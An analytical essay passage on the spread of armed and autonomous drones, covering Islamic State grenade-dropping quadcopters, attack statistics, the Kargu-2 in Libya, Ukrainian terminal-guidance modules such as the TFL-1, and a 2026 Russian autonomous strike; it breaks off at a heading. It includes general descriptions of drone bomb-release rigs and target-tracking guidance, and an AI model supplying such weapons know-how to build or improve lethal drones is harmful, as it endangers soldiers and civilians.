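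Armed groups acquired drones separately and much more cheaply. Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf* attributes military-grade drones to only three of them, all backed by Iran: Hezbollah in Lebanon, Hamas in Gaza and the Houthis in Yemen. Other groups had to rely on what they could buy in shops.

Hezbollah learned about drones from Israel's use of them against it. In 1992 Israel used a drone to guide the airstrike that killed the group's leader. By 1997 Hezbollah was reportedly intercepting unencrypted video from Israeli drones, which helped it ambush and kill 12 Israeli soldiers. It flew an Iranian-made drone over northern Israel in 2004, and in 2006 it launched three more, this time carrying explosives. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) lists this as the earliest attack of its kind by an armed group. Israeli fighter jets shot down all three drones, and the next recorded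 attack came eight years later. In 2014 Hamas flew a drone with four missiles under its wings, but the missiles may have been dummies.

The Islamic State had no state sponsor and did far more with drones. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, dates its first drone killing to October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. Soon afterwards the group was dropping grenades from commercial quadcopters, the small four-rotor drones that hobbyists use to take photographs. Its technicians put the grenade in a plastic tube attached to the drone, and a small electric motor pulled out a rod to let it fall. The group also used drones to guide suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul, the Iraqi city it was defending.

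The Islamic State's drone bombings in Iraq and Syria peaked in the spring of 2017, at between 60 and more than 100 a month. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, described a day early that year when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt". The coalition controlled the airspace above the drones, but at first it could only respond to them with small arms fire. In September 2017, observers reported only seven drone sightings.

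Ukrainian soldiers had been flying hobby drones against Russian forces since 2014, but the Islamic State was the first to bomb people with them on such a scale, before any leading military did. This fits the claim that actors behind the frontier are the first to use immature technology.

The Islamic State's use of drones does not fit the claim about cause. The United States could already hit a truck in Mosul with a guided missile, so it had no reason to want a grenade in a plastic tube. The Islamic State did not need anyone to leave a gap for it, because it was losing a war and could buy the parts. O'Neill calls the relevant factor *adoption advantage*, meaning how much an actor would gain from a weapon given what it already has. The United States had almost none in 2016.

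The Islamic State's drone operators also kept aiming by hand, although the gloomier view might have led one to expect an autonomous weapon. O'Neill points out that such a weapon would have needed to recognize only two types of tank, the M1A1 Abrams and the T-72, because no others were in the city, and he thinks this would have been relatively straightforward with freely available software. The group was as desperate and as indifferent to civilian deaths as any actor in this history, but recklessness and a usable technology were not enough to produce an autonomous weapon. Perhaps nobody in the group had the skill, or perhaps a human pilot was cheaper and more accurate.

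### How many attacks

Haugstvedt found 1,122 drone attacks by armed groups between 2006 and 2023 in news reports, existing databases and social media. Subtracting his yearly figures from 2017 onwards, as given in Davis (2025), leaves about 14 attacks from 2006 to 2016.

| Period | 2006–16 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks | about 14 | 252 | 35 | 129 | 105 | 206 | 116 | 265 |

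The Islamic State carried out almost all of the 2017 attacks while defending Mosul and Raqqa, its Syrian capital. The Houthis account for much of the later growth in attacks. They carried out 431 of the 1,122 attacks, compared with 257 by the Islamic State.

International Policy Digest's *The New Arsenal of the Stateless* uses the same data to report 1,107 attacks from 2017 to 2023, one fewer than the sum of the yearly figures. It mistakenly divides this seven-year total by six, giving an average of 184.5 attacks a year instead of about 158.

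*Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?* (Haugstvedt and Jacobsen, 2020) reports 440 attacks. This figure comes from an earlier version of the same collection, so adding it to the later total would count attacks twice, and the difference between the two totals does not measure growth. The 440 attacks include some from before 2016. In the newer data, the running total reaches about 430 at the end of 2019 and 535 at the end of 2020, which suggests that the 440 cases run from 2006 to early 2020.

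All these totals are probably too low. If the Islamic State carried out 60 to 100 bombings a month from March to June 2017, it carried out 240 to 400 in those four months. Even the lower figure is nearly as many as Haugstvedt attributes to it over its whole history. Some of the gap may come from reporters describing a morning of repeated bombing as one attack. Haugstvedt also leaves out attacks that he cannot tie to a date, a place and a target. Mexican officials report far more drone attacks by drug cartels than the 22 he includes, but they don't publish the details he would need to check them.

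GTTAC, a terrorism database, lists 810 attacks under a narrower definition, which requires a political, economic, religious or social goal and an intention to intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims. This definition might exclude a cartel's bombing of a rival over a smuggling route or an ordinary attack on soldiers in a battle.

The harm per attack was usually small. Haugstvedt found casualty figures for 623 attacks, which killed 494 people. At least 200 of them died in two attacks, on a military camp in Yemen and a military college in Syria, both of which used missiles as well as drones. Without those two, the average is about one death for every two attacks. Of all the recorded attacks, half were aimed at the military and about half reached their target, a much higher success rate than Hezbollah had in 2006. Defenders were improving too. They intercepted 21%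 of the attacks in the 2020 collection and 37% in the full one.

### What it takes to use a drone well

Michael Horowitz developed the theory of adoption capacity in his book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to the theory, an innovation that requires new recruitment, training or doctrine will spread slowly even among actors who can afford it. Old and successful organizations often find change harder than new ones because more of their members have built their careers on existing methods. Suicide bombing, one of Horowitz's cases, cost little but required a group to reorganize itself, and newer groups adopted it more readily than established ones such as the IRA. *The Proliferation of Drone Warfare*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, applies the theory to drones.

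The American military's neglect of drones after Vietnam fits the theory. The theory also predicts that a rich state may buy drones and use them badly, as Saudi Arabia seems to have done. O'Neill reports an allegation that Saudi Arabia bought armed drones haphazardly because regional commanders had so much influence and nobody had an overall strategy.

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer checks the predictions of his 2014 dissertation, which applied adoption-capacity theory to drones, against the ten years that followed. He had expected the most advanced drones, which might change a country's whole strategy, to spread little, and smaller tactical drones to spread widely as an addition to ordinary warfare. He concludes that he was largely right. Although he was judging his own predictions, the history of both large and small drones fits his account reasonably well.

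The Islamic State fits too, because its cheap drones required a lot of organization. Rassler found that the group had bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and that a central bureaucracy managed the manufacturing. He thinks the campaign took at least a year to prepare. After the group lost Mosul and Raqqa, recorded attacks by all armed groups fell from 252 in 2017 to 35 in 2018. Anyone could still buy a quadcopter, so the most likely reason is that the Islamic State no longer had the workshops and territory to use them in large numbers.

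The Georgetown article argued that most terrorist organizations would struggle to operate drones, but that states such as Iran might supply the aircraft and the know-how. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 54% of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data. The article did not predict hobby drones, which reduced the money and training that an armed group needed.

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli question the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. They think people underrate the difficulty of drone warfare. A drone strike depends on communications, intelligence and trained crews as well as the aircraft. *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* concludes that the cost of this support, and the experience needed to coordinate it, will keep many countries from using drones effectively. Gilli and Gilli therefore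 did not expect drones to cause more wars or redistribute military power.

Iraq's grounded Chinese drones are what this argument predicts. Azerbaijan is harder to explain, because it is a small state that used purchased drones to great effect. But O'Neill describes those drones as preparing the way for conventional assaults by coordinated ground forces, so Azerbaijan succeeded partly because it also had a competent army. Armenia also relied heavily on old Soviet air defenses. *The Drone Revolution in Military Affairs?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2021) revisited whether drones level the field between strong and weak, a question many people considered settled after Azerbaijan's victory.

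The Gillis were less convincing about small drones. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, May 2016), they argued that current drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures "such as rifle shots and off-the-shelf software". Within a year, General Thomas was complaining that his allies had only rifles to use against drones, and the Islamic State was reportedly bypassing software restrictions by altering its drones or wrapping aluminum over their satellite receivers. The Gillis were right that the drones would not decide the war, and the Islamic State still lost Mosul.

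Much of this disagreement disappears if drones are treated as several technologies rather than one. O'Neill divides autonomous weapons into three classes, which also work for drones that people steer. *Minimum viable products* are homemade weapons built from commercial parts. *Military off-the-shelf* weapons are ready-made products from arms companies, not hobby drones. *Boutique* weapons are costly systems that a few rich states develop for particular purposes.

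| Class | Example among armed drones | Early user | What the leaders were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homemade | Quadcopters that drop grenades | Islamic State | Using better weapons |
| Military off-the-shelf | TB2, Harop | Turkey, Azerbaijan | Refusing to sell to many buyers |
| Boutique | Predator and its worldwide support network | United States | Using it |

The Gillis' objection is strongest for boutique systems and weakest for homemade ones. Laggards were the first to use a weapon mainly when it was too crude for leaders to want. Restraint mattered most for off-the-shelf weapons, because buyers could afford them but could not easily build them, and so needed someone willing to sell.

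O'Neill expects autonomous weapons to follow a similar pattern. He considers homemade ones the most likely to spread, but individually fragile and unlikely to trouble a modern army except in large numbers. For off-the-shelf ones, he thinks will and ethics are a bigger obstacle than technology. If that is right, restraint by a few arms exporters could delay the spread of the more capable off-the-shelf weapons but do almost nothing to slow homemade ones.

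### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Israel, the leader in this field, probably has the best claim to have built the first autonomous weapon that looks like a drone. Its Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defense radar whose signals it detects, without needing a person to approve the target. Israel sold it to China, India, South Korea, Turkey and Azerbaijan. Israel later became more careful, at least in what it offered for sale. O'Neill notes that the Harpy's manufacturer has since avoided fully autonomous targeting and that the later Harop requires human control.

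Radar signals are easy to recognize. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone weapons, told the journalist James Vincent that a child walking down the street will not have a powerful radar in a backpack, but that software working from camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. The first use of a weapon that selects human or vehicle targets by their appearance would therefore be a more worrying milestone than the Harpy. In 2021, many news outlets suggested that such a weapon had already been used.

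In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish help, drove the forces of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli. A UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The panel named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon used there. It added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová, reproduces these passages.

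The panel did not identify which weapon hit which target. It attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, along with other loitering munitions. It described how the Kargu-2 was programmed but did not state that any particular strike took place in autonomous mode. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) emphasizes that the panel also did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Haftar's troops suffered heavy losses, but they were also under fire from howitzers and rockets.

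Even basic facts were soon misreported. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* describes Haftar's soldiers as using the Kargu-2, but according to the panel, they were its targets.

The manufacturer, STM, denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time, the EurAsian Times reported. İsmail Demir, who ran Turkey's defense procurement agency, said the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*.

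Having to press a button doesn't settle whether the Kargu-2 can attack autonomously, because somebody also presses a button to launch a Harpy. The ability to cancel is more important, because an operator can call off an attack only if the drone is still receiving signals, and the panel thought the Kargu-2 could attack without them. The two accounts could both be true if the drone has several modes and Güleryüz was describing the one he considered proper. Demir's assurance was about what Turkish soldiers are supposed to do, but the panel was writing about a Libyan government force.

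STM had also advertised the ability it was now playing down. Its publicity described machine-learning software on board the Kargu that could deal with targets including vehicles and people. In 2025 STM announced a version of the Kargu that homes in on radio signals and called it "fully autonomous", but then described a test in which it struck "under operator control". An arms company has commercial reasons to boast of autonomy and legal and diplomatic reasons to deny having supplied it, so neither kind of statement is strong evidence on its own.

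Experts interpreted the same passage differently. Kallenborn told Vincent that the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but did not think anyone knew whether it had. Kallenborn was more cautious in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), which quotes him as saying that the weapon can attack people autonomously but that "we don't know" if it did.

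If it did, the case would be fairly good evidence for the claim about order, since neither Turkey nor the Libyan government was a leader in AI. It would support the claim about cause only if a more capable military had held back such a weapon.

Similar doubts surround two Russian loitering munitions, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet. Some analysts question whether the KUB-BLA has any AI targeting. The Lancet's manufacturer claims that the drone can find and hit a target by itself, and a captured one contained an Nvidia computer suited to processing video. The computer makes the claim plausible, but it could also help the drone navigate or follow a target that a person had chosen. By early 2024 Russia had used the Lancet more than 900 times in Ukraine, and O'Neill notes that the published videos frequently show a person guiding it.

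Investigators who recover a drone can learn what it was able to do, but not whether it operated autonomously in a particular attack. As Kallenborn put it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." A log might record whether a person chose the target, but a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its log, and any copy belongs to the force that launched it. Outsiders may never know who first used a drone autonomously unless that force publishes its records, as some makers and users of self-guiding drones have had reason to do since 2022.

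## Self-guiding strike drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian companies have described their self-guiding drones much more openly than STM described the Kargu-2, partly because they are looking for customers and investors. Most of these drones have only terminal guidance, so a person still marks the target. Ukraine needed terminal guidance because Russian jamming was stopping ordinary drones just short of their targets.

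The usual Ukrainian strike drone is a *first-person-view* (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. Its pilot watches live video from its camera and steers it into the target. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, so a jammer broadcasting on the same frequencies can drown them out and leave the pilot unable to see or steer.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 meters. A drone flying at 80 kilometers per hour takes 9 to 14 seconds to cross that distance, and without a pilot's control it will usually crash before reaching the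 equipment.

Pilots also lose the signal when hills or buildings block it, which happens more often as a drone descends. Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with its drones. Even when the link works, the video can arrive two or three seconds late, and in that time a truck moving at 36 kilometers per hour travels 20 to 30 meters.

Drones can avoid jamming by replacing the radio with an optical fiber that unspools behind them. But kilometers of cable can tangle, and shortages have made it expensive, according to Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*. Software that steers the drone needs no cable and requires less skill from the pilot, which matters to Ukraine because its army has far fewer soldiers than Russia's. Training on the self-guiding systems takes between half an hour and a day, CSIS reports. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is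 Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) finds that both armies want to get past jamming and rely less on human operators.

### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance hands the last part of the pilot's job to a small computer on the drone. CSIS describes two products that do this, the widely used VGI-9 and a module from the Kyiv company The Fourth Law. Both follow roughly the same steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears in the camera image, and uses an enlarged view to check what it is.
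2. The pilot marks the target and flips a switch. The software draws a box around it.
3. In each new frame of video, the software finds the target again and moves the box to it. In The Fourth Law's module, a neural network also redraws the target's outline as it moves and grows in the picture.
4. A separate program steers the drone. If the box drifts to the left, for example, the drone turns left, and it keeps correcting until it hits.

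Tracking and steering happen entirely on the drone, so a jammer cannot interrupt them. But the pilot must mark the target before the drone enters the jammed area. A system that can lock on from 500 meters away can beat a jammer with a range of 300 meters, but one that needs to be within 200 meters cannot. If the radio link still works, a pilot using the VGI-9 can still nudge the drone toward a weaker part of a tank's armor.

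Jamming may also begin before the pilot has found a target. For this case, both products have a cruise mode that keeps the drone flying in the same direction until it leaves the jammed area and the pilot regains control.

The tracking software follows a pattern in the image and can lose it in fog, darkness or behind trees. It may also switch to a similar vehicle nearby. If the pilot has marked an inflatable decoy tank, the drone will attack it. Soldiers told CSIS that they expect these drones to land within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drones will probably hit a tank but not necessarily where its armor is thin.

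Moving targets are harder to hit. CSIS says the VGI-9 can strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometers per hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025), published six months later, states that Ukraine's AI drones "can’t hit moving trucks yet". Both could be true if CSIS's figure applies to a clear view of an open road and the newspaper was describing ordinary conditions at the front.

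Self-guidance also creates a danger that an ordinary FPV drone mostly lacks. A drone that locks on from 500 meters away at 80 kilometers per hour flies for another 22 seconds before impact. If a civilian car stops beside the target in that time, after the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack. An ordinary drone that lost its link would probably have crashed before reaching either vehicle.

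### When the software chooses

*Automatic target recognition* is software that searches the camera image for objects, classifies each one as a tank, truck, person or something else, and tracks it. CSIS found that it typically recognized targets from about a kilometer away in combat, and from up to two kilometers in the best conditions.

One example is ZIR, a module the size of a bar of soap that fits many kinds of drone. Its makers trained it on publicly available images to recognize infantry, artillery, armored vehicles, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. It can lock on to a target from a kilometer away. Recognizing civilian cars is useful both for sparing them and for attacking them, and soldiers on both sides drive them.

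A drone with such software becomes an autonomous weapon when the software's choice of target goes to the steering program without anyone's approval. This is a small engineering change, because the recognition software, rather than the pilot, now draws the box around the target. Smith argues in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that most policymakers have been unwilling to admit how small the change is.

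The consequences of the change depend heavily on where the drone flies. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software correctly flags 90% of military trucks but also wrongly flags 10% of civilian vehicles. On a stretch of front with eight military trucks and two civilian vehicles, about 3% of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. In a town with two military trucks and 98 civilian vehicles, that share rises to about 84%. A success rate from the front therefore cannot establish that the same software is safe in a town.

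### The TFL-1 module

The Fourth Law's module, the TFL-1, is among the best documented of these products. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who had co-founded a pet-camera company, started The Fourth Law in 2023. dev.ua quotes Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of Ukraine's 58th Brigade, as saying that his pilots had used the TFL-1 since March 2025. The company announced the module that July, together with its first round of investment from Europe, the United States and Canada, according to *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (Hubina, 2025).

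The module, a camera and a small computer, replaces the drone's front camera. CSIS puts its price at $50 to $100, while Carnegie AI Safety puts it at $150 to $620. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's weapons industry, lists a complete drone with the module installed, the Lupynis-10, at $480, which is less than the top of Carnegie's range. The manufacturer says guidance adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone, which for the Lupynis-10 would be about $45 to $80. The higher prices may include extras such as a thermal camera. A night-vision version of the Lupynis-10 costs 48,000 hryvnias, or about $1,100, according to RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*.

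The manufacturer says the module takes over only for roughly the last 500 meters and works only on quadcopters, not fixed-wing drones. It told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI would not replace drone pilots in the next two to three years, though AI might carry out some standard missions alone within five to ten. The company also thinks people overuse the word "swarm", often for drones that coordinate only in basic ways.

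By the time of that article, more than 30 Ukrainian military formations were using the TFL-1. The range has since grown, and DroneXL (2026) describes a drone with the module that can lock on from up to 1,000 meters away, but emphasizes that a human still finds the target and commits to the strike. According to TechRadar, Azhnyuk announced in July 2026 that a drone using his company's guidance had hit a Russian logistics target after flying 110 kilometers.

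The Fourth Law plans to go beyond terminal guidance, which is the first of five stages in its plan. The third is "autonomous search and destroy". For the second stage, the company launched the TFL-2 in 2025, which lets a drone drop a bomb and return. The operator still marks the target, and the software calculates when to release the bomb based on speed, wind and altitude. In December 2026 the company joined with Odd Systems, a thermal camera maker that Azhnyuk also founded, to increase production, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026).

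In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it produced that year. Adoption has been slower than Azhnyuk hoped. In September 2025 he expected most front-line drones to have this kind of guidance within six to nine months, but ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* reports that in August 2026 the defense ministry still described equipping every front-line drone as a long-term goal. By then more than 200 Ukrainian companies were working on drones with AI, and soldiers could choose from 46 such products on a government marketplace.

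### How often guided drones hit

The best-known estimate comes from CSIS, which reports that guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Nobody measured this in a controlled trial. People from several military organizations and companies told CSIS in interviews that the figures were correct, and some of those companies sell guidance systems.

The Fourth Law's figure is similar, with Ukraine's Arms Monitor reporting a hit rate of about 80% for the Lupynis-10 in combat. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that one front-line unit's first ten launches all hit their targets. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* also mentions ten successful trial launches, probably the same ones.

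| Drones | Share that hit | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Most small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| FPV drones with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Drones without guidance, overall | 10–20% | Soldiers and companies, to CSIS |
| Drones with guidance | 70–80% | Soldiers and companies, to CSIS |
| Lupynis-10 with TFL-1 in combat | about 80% | Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
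| TFL-1 in a unit's first launches | 10 out of 10 | Le Monde, via RBC-Ukraine |

The ten launches are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. A drone that hits 80% of the time would have a perfect record in about one in nine ten-launch trials, and companies have more reason to publicize a perfect trial than a mediocre one.

CSIS also understates the improvement when it describes guided strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, because its own figures show a rise from 10–20% to 70–80%, a factor of 3.5 to 8. The manufacturer of the TFL-1 claims a smaller gain, of two to four times. A highly skilled pilot who already hits 30–50% of the time would improve by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7. Much of the benefit of guidance may therefore be that an average pilot can do nearly as well as an expert.

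A bigger problem is that it is unclear which flights each of these figures includes. Terminal guidance can help only a drone that gets close enough to lock on. If enemy fire, faulty batteries and jamming stop 40% of drones before that point, even perfect guidance cannot raise the hit rate above 60% of launches. A rate of 70% to 80% must therefore mean either that few drones fail on the way or that the rate covers only those that get close enough to lock on. If unguided drones are counted from launch and guided ones from lock-on, the comparison overstates the benefit of guidance.

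One piece of evidence suggests that the improvement is real. CSIS reports that units can often destroy a target with one or two guided drones where they used to need eight or nine. If one hit destroys a target, that would mean the hit rate rose from about 11–13% to at least 50%. These figures come from the same kind of interviews, but units have practical reasons to track how many drones they use.

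*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article in the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, gives a more recent figure of up to 95% for interceptors that shoot down other drones. This figure is not comparable with the rates for strikes on vehicles and soldiers, because an interceptor's target stands out against the sky and has no civilians next to it.

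### Ten drones without a pilot

On June 10, 2026, *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the source as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defense industry. The source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, made his money in computer games and now has a drone company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, he was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event.

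By his account, Ukrainian forces launched ten quadcopters toward the front line and switched them to a "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched a defined area and attacked what it found. The drones sent back no video and received no commands, so nobody could call them off. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit two Russian soldiers and a truck.

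The date and place of the test are approximate. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts it around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* puts it during the 2023 Ukrainian counteroffensive.

UNITED24 Media notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are still the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way. He makes drones and may benefit from a reputation for being first. His claim is at least plausible, since the necessary parts were all available in 2024. It also shows how secrecy can mislead researchers. In March 2025, after the supposed test, CSIS wrote that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine.

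If the account is accurate, the drones did not perform especially well. They are known to have hit three targets. The others may have crashed, found nothing, struck a target that another drone had already hit, or hit something that the inspection missed. Because there was no video, nobody could check what the software had mistaken for a target or whether it had recognized the soldiers as soldiers. Using a drone that attacks everything it finds is tolerable only where no one but the enemy is present.

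Kokhanovskyy called this a test, but the drones attacked real enemies, so it counts as combat use. Ukraine would then be the first country known to have deployed a small drone that hunts people by itself, unless the Kargu-2 hunted people this way in Libya in 2020. Either case supports the claim that actors behind the frontier deploy such weapons first, unless a leading military had already done so in secret.

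Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. One likely reason is the defense ministry's rules, which UNITED24 Media reports prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. That report describes the 2026 rules, though, which may not have applied two years earlier. The trial's modest result may be another reason. If the usual estimates are right, ten drones with terminal guidance and human pilots would have hit seven or eight targets, and the pilots would have known what they were hitting.

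Later accounts of strikes without operators are harder to interpret. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, published *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"; Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026). One person quoted in the article is delighted that the AI can see a target from a kilometer away, even when the person cannot, and guide the drone to it with a little square. The square suggests that somebody was still watching a screen. The quotation describes target recognition followed by automatic steering, and does not establish that the drone attacked without anyone's approval.

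Official Ukrainian policy still opposed removing that approval. The defense ministry opened an AI center called A1 in March 2026, and its staff endorsed keeping a human in the loop in LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* ("The question is not how to reach 100% autonomy", 2026). In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported that the technology could not yet fully replace an operator.

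### The argument from necessity

Defenders of Ukraine's approach argue that a country fighting for its survival can reasonably accept errors that a safe country should not. If Russia wins, Ukrainians may lose their state and many will lose their lives. Waiting for better software also means that soldiers must do the dangerous work themselves in the meantime. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible".

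Terminal guidance hardly needs this defense, because the alternative is usually a drone that loses contact with its pilot and crashes near the target, or an artillery barrage over a much larger area. If guided drones hit what the pilot marked more often than these alternatives do, they may well endanger fewer civilians, even though the pilot sometimes cannot cancel the strike.

Letting the software choose targets is harder to justify, because its mistakes may harm civilians who never agreed to its use. International humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians whether they are winning or losing. The rule can't depend on how the war is going, because almost any government can describe its war as a fight for survival, as Russia's does. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield pressures will "completely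 push aside" human decisions about proportionate force and sparing civilians.

Ukraine has a strong reason, which an invader lacks, to use these drones carefully. Much of the fighting takes place on its own territory, so many of the civilians a drone might kill by mistake are Ukrainians.

The software gets little outside scrutiny. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets and retrain them often because Russia keeps changing its decoys and camouflage, so a test of one version may not apply to the next. The companies also encrypt the software to stop Russia from copying it, which prevents independent reviewers from inspecting it. The ministry certifies products, including the TFL-1, before units can buy them through official channels, but CSIS describes certification mainly as a way to speed up purchases. CSIS also warns that models whose reasoning nobody can inspect will behave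 unpredictably in combat.

Automation bias may also make human approval a weaker safeguard than the rules imply, and Hoskins calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". The problem will probably get worse once software finds targets that the operator cannot see. That is a reason to give operators more time and better images, but not obviously a reason to stop requiring their approval, since an operator who usually defers to the software can still stop some attacks.

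Ukraine has few written rules on autonomous weapons. UNITED24 Media reports that the country has no official policy on deploying them beyond the ministry's prohibition, and CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian law did not define them. Some Ukrainian military experts worry that international agreements would hold their country back while Russia ignored them. The Fourth Law disagrees, and told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that such agreements are "a competitive advantage, not a constraint", because higher standards for testing and oversight make it easier to work with foreign partners. A company that raises money abroad has a commercial reason to say this, but that reason also pushes it to make safer products.

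### Was Ukraine filling a gap?

Soldiers, officials and manufacturers consistently attribute Ukraine's development of self-guiding drones to jamming and the shortage of soldiers, both of which would have existed whatever other countries did. Nothing in this history suggests that Ukraine developed the drones because a more capable country had refrained from doing so. The timing of their spread is also consistent with jamming as the cause. In 2024, when Ukraine was already using dozens of domestically made systems, Euromaidan Press, citing *Reuters*, reported that jamming had made traditional drones increasingly ineffective.

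Leading militaries were already using terminal guidance before Ukraine put it on drones. The American Javelin, an anti-tank missile that entered service in the 1990s, also steers itself to a target that a soldier has marked, and Ukraine fired many of them in 2022. Ukraine made the same function cheap enough to add to a mass-produced $500 drone. It may have been the first to do so, but the leading militaries had no comparable need.

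American companies were also trying to supply Ukraine. According to CSIS, Skydio sent drones that failed against Russian jamming, then redesigned them after more than 30 visits to the country. Shield AI received a Ukrainian order for over 200 drones when it could build only 120 a year. Ukraine needed hundreds of thousands of cheap drones that worked under jamming, more than these companies could provide.

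The 2024 test more plausibly filled a gap that other militaries had left open out of caution, because a richer military could probably have built a drone that attacked everything in an area. But nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that anyone else's restraint influenced the decision to try it. If the United States had already fielded such a drone, Ukraine would have had the same reasons to try one, and perhaps more, since it could have asked the United States for some.

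Ukraine's later conduct also fits poorly with the idea that a desperate actor will deploy whatever it can. It had a motive, a large drone industry and, if Kokhanovskyy is right, a working prototype, yet two years later its defense ministry still required a person to verify targets. Some of this restraint may exist only because the software does not yet work well enough, and it could disappear as the software improves. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, warned in 2025 that autonomous weapons would soon make the battlefield "totally ruthless". Euromaidan Press wrote that Ukraine had 18 months to get ahead of Russia, which was developing its own autonomous drones.

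## The Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, and the explosion killed three people. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap winged model made of plywood and foam. On August 24, *The New York Times* reported that nobody had been steering it. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian drones, told the newspaper that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

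According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, Ukrainian experts think a person programmed the drone to fly to the gas station. There it would use software trained to recognize a certain kind of object, such as a propane tank, to find a target and attack it. Before it got that far, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, Tom's Hardware reports. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

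At first, Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, announced that the drone had struck the grounds of the gas station and damaged cars there, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. He reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The later account of the crash is probably more reliable, because investigators had examined the wreckage by then. More drones attacked that evening and injured another four people, according to LB.ua's *Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhya leaves injured* (2026).

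### Evidence that nobody was steering

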